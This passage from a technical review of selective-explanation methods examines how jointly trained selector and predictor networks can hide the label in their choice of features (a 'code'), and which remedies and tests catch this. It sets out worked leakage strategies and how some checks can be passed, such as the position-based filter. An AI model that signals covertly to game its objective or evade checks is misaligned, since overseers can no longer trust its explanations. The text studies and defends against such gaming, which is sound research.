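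Its masks are continuous, so a feature that counts as unselected can still influence the prediction. If a normally distributed switch has a mask value of 0.4, the blended value has a correlation of 0.55 with the real value and the same sign 69% of the time. For a yes-or-no feature, blending can even reveal the mask, because a blended value such as 0.7 never occurs in the data.

Hide&Seek also draws each fill independently of the visible features, so the predictor could recognize a fill that doesn't match them, such as a card bill of 200 for a customer whose other monthly bills are around 50,000. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the predictor would first have to learn how the features normally relate, which is much harder than learning what a zero means. When they gave the synthetic features correlations of up to 0.9, Hide&Seek still selected the switch at least 99.4% of the time. They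 also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. These did no better, and on one dataset the share of relevant features found fell from 98% to 89%.

Leakage is still possible when both conditions are met. In the three-feature tree, $x_2$ determines the likelier label when $x_1 = 1$, and $x_3$ determines it otherwise. A selector could always hide $x_1$ and $x_3$, and keep $x_2$ only when its value equals the likelier label, which happens for 75% of inputs. For the rest, a coin flip replaces $x_2$ and matches the likelier label half the time. The value the predictor receives for $x_2$ then equals the actual label in 80% of cases, compared with 70% for the real $x_2$. The extra accuracy comes from the selector's choice of when to hide $x_2$, even though the masks are binary, the fills follow the correct distribution, and the completed inputs look exactly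 like real data. At a penalty of 0.15 per feature, this selector scores −0.613, slightly better than the −0.625 of a selector that leaks nothing and shows $x_1$ and the relevant feature.

At a penalty of 0.05, the honest selector wins easily, −0.425 to −0.538. Random fills make a code noisy, so a code helps only when the penalty on visible features is high. Hide&Seek's final penalty in the synthetic experiments was only about 0.027 per feature, which may help explain why the switch stayed visible. The same kind of selector could exploit the LEX objective, because LEX's argument also depends on how the completed inputs look, not on why the selector kept certain values.

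### Correlated credit data

Ellinson and colleagues also used real records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose bills and payments correlate strongly from month to month. They generated the labels from known formulas so they could check which selected features were relevant. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of relevant features found, and the second is the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant.

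| What determines the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Squares of four features | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Mixed formula with four features | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Age switches between product and squares | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Age switches between product and mixed formula | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
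| Age switches between squares and mixed formula | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

When the label depended on the squares of four features, INVASE found all of them, while Hide&Seek found only 67%. The formula has no switch, so a code in the mask is unlikely to explain the gap. The four features appear to be bills from consecutive months. If two bills are nearly equal, the selector can drop one and lose little information, and the penalty rewards it for doing so. Hide&Seek predicted these labels slightly better than INVASE did, even though its explanations were less complete.

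Where age acts as a switch, Hide&Seek found the most relevant features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. Ellinson and colleagues do not report how often each method selected age itself. That figure would have been useful because independent fills should be easiest to recognize in real correlated data.

### An attacker for text codes

Researchers who train selectors on text mostly keep joint training and add another network, as Yu and colleagues did with the complement predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker, which searches each review for text that makes the predictor output the wrong label. Suppose the selector marks positive reviews by selecting a full stop, and the predictor has learned this code. Negative reviews contain full stops too, so the attacker can select one and make the predictor output "positive".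 The predictor is then trained to give each label a probability of 0.5 for whatever the attacker selects.

This makes a code less rewarding but does not eliminate it. If the selector shows a full stop for every positive review and the attacker finds one in every negative review, the predictor's targets for a lone full stop are 1 and 0.5 equally often. Its best output is then 0.75, which still favours the correct label. Negative reviews seldom contain a word like "superb", so the attacker can rarely select it. The predictor can therefore be more confident about that word, and the selector does better by choosing it.

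Liu and colleagues motivate the method with an experiment on beer reviews. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, without rewarding it for good predictions. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same snippets. They conclude that the snippets contain little sentiment and that the predictor learned meaningless patterns. However, the predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training snippets. The 58% probably also understates the sentiment in the snippets, since the classifier was never trained on fragments.

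The results on explanation quality are more convincing. Adding the attacker to the 2016 method brought its selections closer to human annotation in all nine beer-review settings. With 10% of the words selected for appearance, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Some gains were much smaller, such as the rise from 58.8 to 59.7 for palate with 20% of the words selected. Each text experiment used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

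Attacks on the ordinary 2016 method succeeded very often, which suggests that its predictor responded to patterns unrelated to the label. Training the predictor against the attacker lowered the success rate to about 50%. But the test used the same kind of attacker as the training, so it doesn't show that the predictor would resist a different kind.

Codes remain common in practice. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that building the selector and predictor from pre-trained language models makes the problem worse, and that the selected words include many meaningless tokens. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) used selectors to generate altered training texts, and most of the networks developed a code. They usually selected the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class.

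As a remedy, the project saved copies of the networks during training and discarded any whose selected positions differed between the classes by more than 20% in any part of the text. This check needs no extra network, so it is worth running on any text selector. But it detects only codes based on position, so a selector that chose commas for one class and full stops for the other could pass if both were spread evenly through the text.

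### A selector that starts with nothing visible

SUWR, a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues, reveals features in several rounds. The selector starts without any information about the input, so its first choice follows the same rule for every input. In each later round, it receives only the features it has already revealed, and either stops or reveals more. It can't hide a feature again. Its choices therefore never depend on a value that the final explanation leaves out.

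This rules out leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it, even if the predictor trains jointly with the selector. In the three-feature tree, SUWR has to reveal the switch, $x_1$, before it can choose between $x_2$ and $x_3$. At the penalty of 0.15, where an ideal REAL-X selector hides the switch, SUWR does best by showing both the switch and the relevant feature.

The guarantee makes SUWR slower and less flexible. The selector needs one forward pass per round rather than a single pass overall. Photographs are a harder problem because the selector starts with no information about where the object is. It has to reveal some pixels blindly, and these stay in the explanation even if they turn out to be background.

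### Tests by other researchers

REAL-X appears to be the only one of these remedies that other research groups have tested for encoding, and the results depend on how many features it is allowed to select. When Ellinson and colleagues let it choose the number of features, it always selected the switch if the features were independent, and did so about 97% to 99% of the time if their correlation was 0.7 or higher. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch per picture, its mask left out the colour that decided which animal mattered.

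The other evidence comes from the researchers who proposed each method. Senetaire and colleagues counted pixels in the wrong panel, Ellinson and colleagues counted how often the switch was missing, and Liu and colleagues attacked their own predictor. Ganjdanesh and colleagues do not report a test for encoding. Ellinson and colleagues do not report scores for Hide&Seek on EVAL-X or on STRIPE-X, which penalizes encoding directly. Their synthetic data would suit STRIPE-X because eleven features allow only 2,048 masks, and a good selector would use only two of those masks for most inputs.
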